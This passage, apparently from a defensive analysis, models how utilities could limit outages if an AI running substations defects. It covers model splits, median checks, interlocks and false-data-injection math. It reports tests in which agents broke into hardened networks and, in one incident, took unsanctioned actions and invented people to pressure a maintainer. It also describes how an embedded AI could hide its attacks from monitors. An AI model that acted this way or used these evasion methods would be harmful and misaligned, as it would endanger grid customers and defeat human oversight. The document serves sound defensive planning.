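The utility could divide the work among three models that fail independently. One runs the 100-megawatt substation, another runs the 80- and 20-megawatt substations, and the third runs the 60- and 40-megawatt substations. Each model then controls 100 megawatts, so the utility loses 100 megawatts if one model defects, 200 if two do and 300 if all three do. No other division among three models reduces the largest loss a single defector can cause, because three groups that add up to 300 can't all be smaller than 100.

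Alternatively, the utility could keep the single model but let only an on-site crew operate the largest substation, which would limit the worst loss to 200 megawatts. That is worse than the three-way split if only one of the three models would defect, the same if two would, and better if all three would.

A utility that can afford both measures can reduce the loss further. With a crew at the largest substation and two models sharing the rest in the same pairs as before, one defector causes a loss of 100 megawatts, and the loss can never exceed 200.

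### How many substations can lie

For the threshold approach, suppose each of the five substations reports the grid's frequency to a control centre. The steady-state frequency is the same throughout an interconnected system, according to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, North America's grid reliability body. The five reports should therefore be nearly the same, and the centre can take the median.

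If three substations accurately report 59.99, 60.00 and 60.01 hertz and two falsely report 61, the median is 60.01, which is close enough. If one of the three also reports 61, the median becomes 61. The median therefore works only if fewer than half of the reports are false, which is the familiar limit for sensors. *Fully Distributed Resilient State Estimation based on Distributed Median Solver* (Lee, Kim and Shim, 2020) gives the same limit for groups of sensors.

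The three-way split gives the models one, two and two substations. The median therefore stays reliable if any one model defects, but any two models together hold at least three of the five substations and can set the median to any value. Other splits give different results.

| Substations run by each model | Loss if the worst one defects | Loss if the worst two defect | Median survives any one defector |
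|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 80 and 20 / 60 and 40 | 100 MW | 200 MW | Yes |
| 100 and 80 / 60 and 40 / 20 | 180 MW | 280 MW | Yes |
| 100 / 80 / 60, 40 and 20 | 120 MW | 220 MW | No |

In the bottom row, one model runs the three smallest substations, which serve only 120 megawatts but supply most of the reports. The top and middle rows pass the median test equally well, even though a single defector in the middle row can cut off 180 megawatts. A planner who used only one of these tests could easily pick the wrong arrangement.

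A reliable frequency reading can help expose a model that trips its own substations, though it can't prevent the trip. Frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. If a model trips the largest substation and keeps reporting that the customers there have power, the honest substations will measure a jump in frequency. Operators at the control centre can then tell that load has disappeared, but not where. If the five substations belong to a much larger interconnected system, the jump may be too small to stand out. The operators also can't use a median to check the load reported by a substation, because only that substation measures it.

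### How quickly the staff respond

Suppose the single model again controls all five substations. If it trips one per step, starting with the largest, and the staff cut it off after two steps, the loss is 180 megawatts. The outsider with a budget of two could cause the same loss, so the speed of the response sets the budget here, much as Arguello and colleagues suggested. Cutting the model off after one step would limit the loss to 100 megawatts, while waiting until after the third would let it reach 240.

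If the model trips all five substations at once, the loss is 300 megawatts however fast the staff respond. So a quick response saves 120 megawatts only if something forces the model to trip them one at a time.

The staff might also discover the model's intentions before it acts. Suppose audits and tests have a 5 percent chance of revealing them each month, independently of earlier months. The chance that they stay hidden for a year is then 0.95¹², or about 54 percent.

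That matters most if the model has a reason to wait. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that a patient attacker waits until it is likely to succeed, so its success rate depends on its patience as well as on the defences. Suppose demand on the invented grid is now at half its peak. An attack today would cut off 150 megawatts, and an attack at next year's peak would cut off 300. If the attacker has a 54 percent chance of staying undiscovered until then, waiting would cut off 162 megawatts on average, so an attacker that cares only about expected damage waits. If the monthly chance of discovery rises to 6 percent, that average falls to 143 megawatts, and the attacker acts today.

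Monitoring therefore reduces the expected loss from 300 megawatts to 150. It can't reduce the loss further, because the attacker can strike before the next audit, however good the audits become.

### What the sceptic would fund

A sceptic would multiply each loss by its probability, counting each outage once however long it lasts. If the AI running the substations has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of dropping the whole load, the expected loss is 0.03 megawatts a year. If each substation also has a 1 percent yearly chance of ordinary failure, the expected loss is 3 megawatts a year, a hundred times as much. On these figures, the utility should spend its money on maintenance.

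The 1 percent figure is invented, but real data suggest it is reasonable. *Analysis of AC Transformer Reliability*, published by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, reports 1,204 major failures in more than 425,000 transformer-years of operation, or about 0.28 percent a year. An earlier survey, *Development and Results of a Worldwide Transformer Reliability Survey*, found 964 major failures in 167,459 transformer-years between 1996 and 2010, or about 0.58 percent a year. Other substation equipment can also fail, though not every transformer failure cuts off customers. Even at 0.28 percent, the expected loss from ordinary failures would be 0.85 megawatts, far above 0.03 megawatts.

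No comparable evidence supports the 1-in-10,000 figure. Whether the sceptic's ranking is right depends on the true chance of defection, which nobody can measure. If it is one in 1,000, the expected loss from defection is 0.3 megawatts, a tenth of the loss from ordinary failures at the 1 percent rate. At one in 100 the two losses are equal, and at one in 10 the loss from defection is ten times as large.

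Waiting for evidence would take too long. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use a medical rule of thumb for complications they have never seen. After n cases without the event, the upper 95 percent limit on its probability is about 3/n. To bring that limit down to one in 10,000 a year, utilities would need 30,000 system-years without a joint defection, which would take a thousand AI-run grids 30 years.

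Software engineers faced the same problem long ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that if a program has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. Ten years without a failure would give even odds of another ten. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, likewise conclude that quantifying the reliability of such software would take an impractical amount of testing.

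These calculations probably give too much weight to a clean record. They treat failures as random, but a patient attacker keeps its record clean until it attacks. A thousand grids running copies of one model may also provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials, because they would all share any fault in the model.

Brown and Cox give a further reason not to treat the probability of an attack like a failure rate, which is that the attacker may learn something the defender doesn't know. In their example, a terrorist can attempt attack A, which both sides give a 30 percent chance of success, or attack B, which they give 60 percent. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 by defending against that attack alone, or to 200,000 by defending against both. Defending against B alone looks best, since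 B is more likely to succeed and the terrorist would therefore choose it. But if the terrorist can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40 percent chance that they learn it won't and switch to A. Defending against B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, and defending against both saves 576,000. An AI system that runs the substations is well placed to find out whether an attack will work, because it may know the condition of the defences better than the people who bought them.

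### Comparing the designs

The next table applies all four approaches to four possible designs. It assumes the reports from the crew's substation are honest. The cut-off column assumes all the models defect but together trip only one substation per step. The last column assumes each model has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of defecting and tripping everything it runs.

| Who runs the substations | One model defects | All models defect | Cut off after two trips | Median survives one defector | Expected loss per year |
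|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 300 MW | 300 MW | 180 MW | No | 0.03 MW |
| One model, crew at the largest | 200 MW | 200 MW | 140 MW | No | 0.02 MW |
| Three models | 100 MW | 300 MW | 180 MW | Yes | 0.03 MW |
| Two models, crew at the largest | 100 MW | 200 MW | 140 MW | Yes | 0.02 MW |

Expected loss is the same with three models as with one. Each model controls a third of the load, but there are three that might defect, so the average is the same whether or not they fail independently. Under the sceptic's method, the split is better only if a 300-megawatt blackout is more than three times as bad as a 100-megawatt one. It may well be, since after a total blackout no part of the grid is still working to help the rest.

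The split does change the chance of a total blackout. If the three models were independent, the chance of all three defecting in the same year would be one in a trillion. That figure is unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini report that versions of the same program written by separate teams fail together more often than independence would imply, partly because the same inputs are hard for all of them.

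The design with two models and a crew at the largest substation is best or tied for best in every column. If the crew cost nothing, a utility could therefore choose that design without deciding which approach is right.

But the crew costs money, and the disagreement returns once that cost is counted. Suppose the same money could pay for maintenance that halves ordinary failures, saving an average of 1.5 megawatts a year. Using the crew to keep the largest substation out of the AI's control saves an average of 100 megawatts multiplied by the yearly chance that the model running it would defect. If that chance is one in 10,000, the crew saves 0.01 megawatts a year, and maintenance is a far better purchase. The crew is worth more only if the chance is above 1.5 percent.

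Brown and Cox propose a way to decide without settling on one probability. The planner sets a range of probabilities that the evidence allows and picks the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that range. This is more honest than choosing one figure, but it doesn't help the utility much here, because the utility must still settle where the range should end. Both options have their highest expected loss at the top of the range, so the planner buys the crew if the range extends above 1.5 percent and maintenance if it doesn't.

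Three facts about real systems could narrow that argument, though more arithmetic on the invented grid won't settle it. The first is what limits the attacker, since a model that has to trip substations one at a time may do much less harm than one that can trip all five together. The second is whether the defenders can notice the attack and still stop it, as the cut-off after two trips assumes. The third is how many systems would act together, which with three models is the difference between losing 100 megawatts and losing all 300.

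## What limits an attacker that already runs the equipment

An AI attacker that needs no attack teams can still face limits. A utility may let it forecast demand but not open breakers, and some equipment has locks that no software can release. A planner has to know which limits would hold if the system tried to get past them, because only those reliably keep an asset out of its reach.

### What utilities let AI systems do

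Language models probably operate very little grid equipment today. The analyst firm Verdantix finds in *Market Insight* that adoption is growing in forecasting and planning but remains limited in real-time autonomous control because of security, regulatory and operational risks. Leaders from Dominion Energy, Duquesne Light and Southern Company were similarly cautious at a 2026 industry conference, according to T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*. Wilden reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

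The US Department of Energy's laboratories are also working mainly on AI that advises operators. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), proposes a chatbot that understands power-system information and is trustworthy enough to help with operations. According to Energy Central, an industry forum, the laboratory's pilot, eGridGPT, validates its recommendations on a simulated copy of the grid and leaves the decision to the operator. CSDET's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* describes an Idaho National Laboratory review of how vendors are building AI into the software that utilities use to monitor and control their grids. That software may already have the authority to switch grid equipment, and an AI feature built into it could inherit that authority.

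There seems to be no public record from 2026 of an AI agent switching grid equipment without a person's approval. California's outage agents, perhaps the closest case, leave the final decision to human reviewers. Conventional automation already adjusts generators every few seconds and reconnects lines after brief faults without human approval. A utility could therefore give an AI system unsupervised control through the same channels, without building anything new.

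An AI that only gives advice has an empty access set, but it can still do harm through the people who follow the advice. Suppose it forecasts demand of 60 megawatts for the invented town on a day when the town needs 100. If the crews start only the largest station, the town is 40 megawatts short until they can start another. But the crews would notice the shortage at once and could stop trusting the forecasts.

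CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the most detailed official advice on where to limit AI. The US cybersecurity agency wrote it with Australia's Signals Directorate and seven other agencies. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance sorts typical uses of AI by control level. Predictive models usually work on the lower levels, close to the equipment, where they look for early signs of faults. Language models usually work in the business networks at the top, on data that may come from the control network.

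As an exception near the bottom of the ladder, some modern local controllers already run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. The agencies also expect vendors to sell increasingly sophisticated devices with AI that can modify control. A planner who counts only language models could miss these systems.

The guidance makes humans responsible for functional safety, which means preventing physical harm. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also says utilities should limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. The guidance is voluntary, so a planner can't assume that a given utility has followed any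 of it.

Regulators are still finding out how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The known uses are mostly modest, such as the New York Power Authority's analysis of drone data about vegetation. But the commission's definition of an AI system covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A planner would also need to know which commands each system's account can send to work out an access set.

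Even a good list of what an AI tool can do goes out of date. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, a consultancy's account of federal security audits in 2026, reports that auditors found AI tools with capabilities that earlier reviews had not assessed. For example, a utility might approve a tool that only summarises alarms, and a later update might let the tool act on them.

### Devices that act without the control centre

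Much of a grid's protection works without instructions from the control centre. A protective relay measures current and voltage locally and opens a breaker when the readings indicate a fault, often within a tenth of a second. Some steam turbines have a bolt that flies outward when the shaft spins too fast and trips a mechanism that cuts off the steam. Mechanical interlocks prevent dangerous combinations of switch positions. An earthing switch connects a dead line to the ground so that crews can work on it safely. An interlock can trap the key to that switch until the breaker is open, and no command can release it sooner.

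Protective devices such as relays mainly protect equipment and people, often by disconnecting something, so they are a poor defence against an attacker who wants to cut off the power. They do limit how long the damage lasts. Suppose an AI overloads the only transformer at a substation that serves 100 megawatts. If a relay trips the transformer in time and crews restore it after five hours, customers lose 500 megawatt-hours. If the transformer burns out and a replacement takes a year, they lose 876,000. An interdiction model that measures only megawatts of load shed scores both cases at 100.

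Under-frequency relays also limit the size of an outage. When generation falls short, the grid's frequency drops, and these relays disconnect blocks of customers so that the rest keep their power. They do part of the job that human operators do in the extended formula, though less precisely. If the invented town loses its largest station and the crews run the other two at full output, the town is 10 megawatts short, but relays that disconnect customers in blocks of 15 megawatts would shed 15 megawatts.

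On the five-substation grid, the loss depended heavily on whether an AI had to trip the substations one at a time. Physics doesn't require this, because breakers at different sites can open at the same moment. A timer at one substation can't enforce it either, because it receives no information from the others. Connecting the timers would solve that problem but would give the AI a network to attack.

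A fixed timetable could impose an order on disconnections without any connection between the sites. In a hypothetical scheme, a local controller at each of the five substations accepts, during only one minute of every hour, a remote command to disconnect customers. The substations' turns are 12 minutes apart. Each controller keeps its own time, and the AI can't change the clock or the timetable. If the staff can cut the AI off within ten minutes of the first disconnection, the AI can disconnect only one substation, and the loss is at most 100 megawatts instead of 300.

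The order of the timetable matters if the staff need 20 minutes to respond, which is long enough for two trips. If the substations are in order of size, an attacker could disconnect the two largest and shed 180 megawatts. If the order is 100, 20, 80, 60 and 40 megawatts, then back to 100, two consecutive trips shed at most 140. The timetable also makes the utility less flexible, because although relays could still clear faults at any time, other urgent disconnections would need someone on site.

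A one-way data link is a simpler physical limit for an AI that doesn't need to control anything. CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out of the control network without giving the AI system persistent access to that network, and using one-way transfers where data must reach business networks. If the link has a transmitter at the control network's end and only a receiver at the AI's end, the AI can read measurements but has no path to send commands back.

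### Triton and the safety controller

Many modern relays are small computers, and a utility can often change their settings over a network. In Arguello and colleagues' segmentation model, the attacker uses relays to disconnect customers. A relay can therefore either limit the attacker or be part of its access set, depending on who can send the relay commands.

Attackers can also compromise safety controllers, which are separate computers that monitor an industrial process and shut it down if it becomes dangerous, whatever the main control system is doing. In 2017, intruders put malicious software known as Triton on the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down in June and again in August, and the second shutdown led to the discovery of the software.

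Nobody was hurt, and the shutdowns were probably a mistake by the intruders. The controllers detected an internal fault and put the plant in a safe state, as intended. For a chemical plant, that is a fairly good outcome. But a power station that shuts down safely still leaves the grid short of power, so an attack on its safety controller could cause an outage even when the controller fails as designed.

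The Triton controllers also had a physical key switch that determined whether they would accept new programs. Software could not turn the switch, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed new programs, so it offered no protection. A single case can't show how common such lapses are, but it does show that a planner should find out how each switch is set from someone who has looked at it, not from an AI system's maintenance records.

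A safety device gives less protection if the AI can change its settings over the network. In the fourth view's example of the invented town, local controllers stopped the AI from taking any station below half of its capacity, which limited the loss to 25 megawatts. If the AI can change the settings of the controller at the largest station, it can shut that station down and reduce the other two to 25 and 20 megawatts, which raises the loss to 55 megawatts. If it can change all three controllers, the loss is 100 megawatts, the same as with no controllers.

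### Whether permissions hold

Permissions are the usual way to keep an AI system away from equipment it shouldn't touch, but recent tests give reason to doubt them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

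*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test network.

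*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff or AI system to respond to an intrusion. One standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked the latest updates. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, so it differed from most company networks.

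It also represented a company doing commercial research and had no power equipment to control. AISI also has a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower. Earlier in 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to solve it, in three of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

Zero Energy suggests that an intruder may now need little time and effort to break into another enclave. It doesn't measure the risk of being noticed, which the attack budget also represents, because nobody was there to respond. A planner who chose a small budget to reflect the difficulty of breaking in should probably raise that budget, unless the utility has good evidence that it would catch the intruder.

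Results on real products are less one-sided. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category. Some well-made barriers evidently still stop current models, but the improvement between models makes it risky to assume these barriers will hold for the life of a substation.

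OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can develop working attacks on many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that judgement.

A model that can exceed its permissions won't necessarily do so. AISI had told its models to break into Zero Energy, so the result isn't evidence of whether they would try it without being told to. Other evidence does address that question, and some of it comes from AISI's own mistakes.

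In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but concluded that the narrow escapes depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

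Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times, and the other involved GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about one Mythos 5 run in five, but this rate is not a sound estimate for a control room. Most of the actions were part of one connected line of activity. AISI had disabled some of the safeguards, and a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The agents may also have thought they were in a fictional scenario. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the actions, because agents also took them in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

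AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the agents used it for something else without breaking out of their test environment. This may be the more useful finding for an attack model, because a system's access set has to include everything its account can do, even if its owners granted the access for only one purpose.

Other agents did go beyond the access they had. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, as described earlier. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) notes that Anthropic also disclosed models escaping their constraints during hacking tests. Newer models aren't necessarily better behaved. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

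All of these agents were being tested, and many had been given hacking tasks. An agent that schedules power stations has less reason to attack anything. Even so, the incidents make it hard to defend a worst-case model that assumes permission limits always stop a hostile AI.

### Which limits belong in the model

Mechanical interlocks and manual switches can still harden an asset against an embedded attacker, as long as they block the harmful action itself. For any other limit, the planner has to ask what it would take to remove it. The following classification extends the model.

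| Limit on the AI | What removes it | Treatment in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical interlock, or equipment with no remote control | A person on site | Hardened against the action it blocks |
| Device with a key switch against remote changes | A person who turns the key | Hardened only while the switch is locked |
| Networked relay or safety controller that the AI has no permission to change | A successful intrusion | Outside the access set, but open to attack from the budget T |
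| Permission or firewall | A successful intrusion | Outside the access set, but open to attack from the budget T |
| Written policy or instruction to the AI | The AI's decision to ignore it | Inside the access set |

An AI may be able to operate much more equipment than it is assigned to run. Suppose an AI is assigned to run the 100-megawatt substation on a five-substation grid. Its account can also operate the 80-megawatt substation, although company policy forbids this. The AI has no permission to operate the 60-megawatt substation, but that substation is on the same network. The other two substations can't be controlled remotely.

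If the AI stayed within the utility's job description for it, it could disconnect at most 100 megawatts. A policy doesn't restrain a hostile system, though, and the access the AI already has lets it disconnect 180. If it can also break through one permission, it can disconnect 240. It can't directly disconnect the remaining 60 megawatts, however well it hacks, because someone has to go to the two substations involved and operate them by hand.

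## Whether defenders can see and respond when their systems are compromised

An access set shows what an AI system could damage. The severity of that damage also depends on whether people find out what the system has done and whether they have any equipment left that responds to their commands. Standard interdiction models assume both. Amin (2017), in *Network interdiction and inspection models for cyber-physical security*, criticizes them for giving the defender "perfect observability of the attack" and adds that they typically leave out the computers.

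*Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (McCann and Dahan, 2023) assumes that an attacker can't damage the defender's sensors. In its model, the defender places a limited number of sensors around a network, and the attacker picks components to hit. The paper also assumes that the defender can undo any attack a sensor detects. If one sensor catches 90 percent of attacks and another catches 50 percent, an attack on a component that both of them watch escapes notice only 5 percent of the time. An attacker that runs both sensors could escape notice every time. The assumption that sensors are safe may not hold for one use the paper suggests, security programs on computers, because an intruder may be able to switch such a program off.

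### False readings that fit together

A control centre's state estimation includes a standard check for bad readings. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that a well-informed attacker can get past this check using false data injection, which means altering measurements so that the estimate is wrong but the check still passes.

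They use a simplified, linear description of the grid:

`z = Hx + e`

Here z is the list of readings and x is the true condition of the grid (not the attack plan, as in the interdiction formulas). H describes how each reading depends on that condition, and e is ordinary measurement error. The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to accurate meters. It then compares the readings with what the estimate implies they should be. The difference, z − Hx̂, is called the residual, and the control centre suspects a bad reading if the residual's overall size exceeds a threshold τ:

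`‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ`

Now let the attacker pick any error c that it wants in the estimate, and add a = Hc to the readings. The best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

`(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂`

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual is the same as before. The check measures only whether the readings agree with one another, and these false readings agree as well as the true ones did.

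In a small example, two lines feed a town, with a meter on each line and a third meter where the power enters the town. The third reading should equal the sum of the other two. The true flows are 60 and 40 megawatts, all three meters are equally accurate, and there is no measurement error.

| Readings | Line 1 | Line 2 | Town | Estimated flows | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60 and 40 | 0 |
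| One altered | 40 | 40 | 100 | 46.7 and 46.7 | 11.5 |
| Two altered | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 and 40 | 0 |

An attacker who lowers one meter's reading by 20 megawatts makes it contradict the other readings. Lowering the town's reading by the same amount removes the contradiction, and the control centre accepts an estimate for line 1 that is a third too low.

In a longer paper with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) prove that with m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who can alter any m − n + 1 of the meters can always find an undetectable attack. In the example, that means any two of the three meters. On a large grid, a few well-chosen meters are usually enough. In most cases, the attacker needed only ten of the 1,122 meters on a standard 300-bus grid to put a chosen error into one quantity. Those ten are under 1 percent of the meters, far below the half-of-sensors limit from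 the second view, because only a few meters respond to any one part of a large grid.

Protecting some of the meters can restore the check. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) show in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that protecting a set of "basic" measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. A basic set has just enough measurements to determine the grid's condition on its own. The example has two unknown flows, so the defender must protect two meters. If it protects only the town's meter, the attacker can still report 40 and 60 for the two lines without changing the total of 100.

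An outsider would find this kind of attack hard to arrange. Liu and colleagues note that the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with each maintenance outage and is normally known only to the control centre. The attacker must also alter readings from meters that are often in guarded substations. Karangelos and Wehenkel (2022), in *Cyber–physical risk modeling with imperfect cyber-attackers*, found that having slightly wrong data also weakened simulated attacks on a 24-bus grid. Attackers with wrong figures for the lines' electrical properties chose weaker attacks, though most of these still endangered the grid. Wrong figures for the lines' capacity made the attacks notably less effective.

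The simulation keeps two sets of grid data, one for the attacker and a correct one that only the operator has. If an embedded AI is both operator and attacker, there is only one set. An AI that schedules maintenance knows which lines are out today, and one that runs the control centre's software could change readings after they arrive, without tampering with a meter. A protected measurement therefore has to reach a person without passing through any system the AI handles.

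An attacker may still face two obstacles. Liu and colleagues say that experienced operators might notice something odd that the software accepts, and that the linear model of the grid becomes inaccurate when the grid is large. That inaccuracy may not hinder an AI much if it has the control centre's own, more accurate model.

### A response to a grid that no longer exists

False readings do no physical harm on their own, but an operator who acts on them can cause it. A competent operator who responds to false readings may therefore do more damage than one who does nothing.

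Imagine a town that draws its power from a distant station over two identical lines. Each line is rated at 50 megawatts, and a relay disconnects it above 60. The town also has a local station that can produce 50 megawatts but costs more to run. In the morning the town needs 50 megawatts, and all of it comes from the distant station. An attacker cuts one line and falsifies the readings so that both appear to be working. The other line now carries the full 50 megawatts, which is within its rating, so nobody loses power.

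In the evening, demand climbs towards 90 megawatts. Operators in the control centre believe they have 100 megawatts of line capacity, so they leave the local station off. When demand passes 60 megawatts, the relay disconnects the remaining line and the whole town loses power. An operator who knew about the cut would have started the local station in time, and no one would have lost power.

In the notation of the standard model, the operator is now solving:

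`min_{y ∈ Y(x′)} cy`

x′ is the damage the control centre believes has occurred, which in this case is none. The actual loss results from applying the chosen y to a grid with the true damage, x. The last stage of the model still contains a minimisation, but it no longer minimises the actual loss.

Engineers call this combination of physical damage and false data a coordinated cyber-physical attack. *Preventing Outages under Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attack with Secured PMUs* (Huang, He and colleagues) models such attacks on several standard test grids. The attacker studies the grid, then disconnects a small number of lines and falsifies both the breaker reports and the readings. The control centre recalculates how much each generator should produce, using its pre-attack map of the grid. Once the generators follow the new plan, lines overload and relays disconnect them. In one attack on a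 118-bus grid, the attacker disconnects one line and causes a second to trip from overload. Their power shifts to other lines, which fail in turn, until 82 lines are out of service.

Huang and colleagues model a defence that uses secured phasor measurement units, sensors that record voltage and current directly. It requires fewer sensors than observing the entire grid would, only enough to stop a hidden attack from making any line trip from overload, even if some false readings still get through.

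| Test grid | Sensors to prevent such trips | Sensors to observe everything |
|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | 2 | 10 |
| 57 buses | 3 | 17 |
| 118 buses | 9 | 32 |
| 300 buses | 31 | 87 |

The figure of 31 comes from a faster, approximate method, so fewer sensors might be enough. All the figures in the middle column apply to one pattern of demand. If demand can vary widely, the 118-bus grid needs 19 sensors instead of nine.

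These numbers are encouraging for a utility on a limited budget, but several of the assumptions behind them don't hold for an embedded AI. The model assumes that the attacker can cut at most two lines, can't cut any line that meets a bus with a secured sensor, and can't falsify readings of the generators' output. An AI with permission to switch lines could open more than two, including those beside the sensors, and an AI that runs a power station could misreport the station's output. A planner could rerun the model with the AI's access in place of the two-line limit, and should expect to need more sensors.

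An attacker may be able to endanger a power grid without disconnecting any of it. *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that falsifies only the apparent location of demand and leaves the total unchanged. The operator then shifts generation to match the false pattern. On an artificial 2,000-bus version of the Texas grid, this left some lines liable to overload if another component failed, even though the operator's software had checked for that risk.

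Chu and colleagues assume the attacker knows how the operator's software works, including its algorithms, reserve rules and generator costs. They concede that this seems unrealistic for an outsider, but defend it as a worst case. An AI that runs the dispatch software would have this knowledge as part of its job.

### Mistaking an attack for a fault

Meters and data links often fail, so control room operators are used to missing readings. *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing* (Kulkarni, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies what a defender loses by mistaking deliberate interference for random failure. The defender in the paper is a robot that must reach a goal, rather than a grid operator. It can query a few sensors to find out where it is, and an attacker can jam some of them. The robot can tell when a sensor has failed, but believes that every failure is random.

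If a robot assumes that sensor failures are random, it can think it is certain to succeed from positions where an attacker is certain to win. It reasons that a random failure can't last forever, so it will eventually get the reading it needs if it keeps trying. In one small example, the attacker jams the same sensor every time the robot needs it, and the robot repeats the same moves indefinitely.

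The result is about certainty in an artificial game and doesn't estimate how often a real control room would make this mistake. It does suggest watching the pattern of failures. If a link drops one reading in ten at random, the chance that it loses any given five in a row is about 1 in 100,000. Staff who see that happen just as a line is overloaded should stop waiting for the link to recover. Kulkarni and colleagues similarly propose looking for a rule behind the failures and comparing it with what an attacker would do.

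An embedded AI that also writes the fault reports could make a pattern in missing meter readings harder to see by giving each missing reading a separate, ordinary explanation. The utility would need someone other than the AI to keep a sample of the records, or at least to visit a few of the meters the AI has reported as broken.

### The 2015 attack in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders used the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine to cut power to about 225,000 customers. It is the main real case of intruders using a grid's own controls to attack it. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the official US account, relies on interviews with staff because the investigators could not review the technical evidence themselves. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state.

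Intruders struck three Ukrainian power companies within 30 minutes of one another. They cut the power by opening breakers from a distance, using remote-access tools or control software. The companies believe the intruders had stolen valid login details beforehand. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training organisation, reports that one company lost 30 substations for three hours. Investigators also found malicious software on the companies' networks, but it had no means of cutting the power.

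During the hack of Ukraine's power grid, staff could see at least some of what the intruders were doing but couldn't stop it. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that workers "watched helplessly" as the intruders disabled substations. E-ISAC and SANS don't list false measurements among the techniques used in the attack.

The intruders also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, ruined devices that connected substations to the control network, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. CyOTE's *Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025), from a programme at Idaho National Laboratory, adds that a flood of phone calls and a planned cut to the telephone system's backup power made it much harder for responders to communicate. At one company, thousands of bogus calls kept customers from reporting outages. The second view's example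 treated customers who lost power as another source of information outside the attacker's control, but in Ukraine the intruders interfered with that source too.

The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) says the outage lasted less than ten hours in total and calls its overall impact relatively low for a country of more than 40 million people. The control systems took much longer to recover, and all three companies were still operating under constraints two months later.

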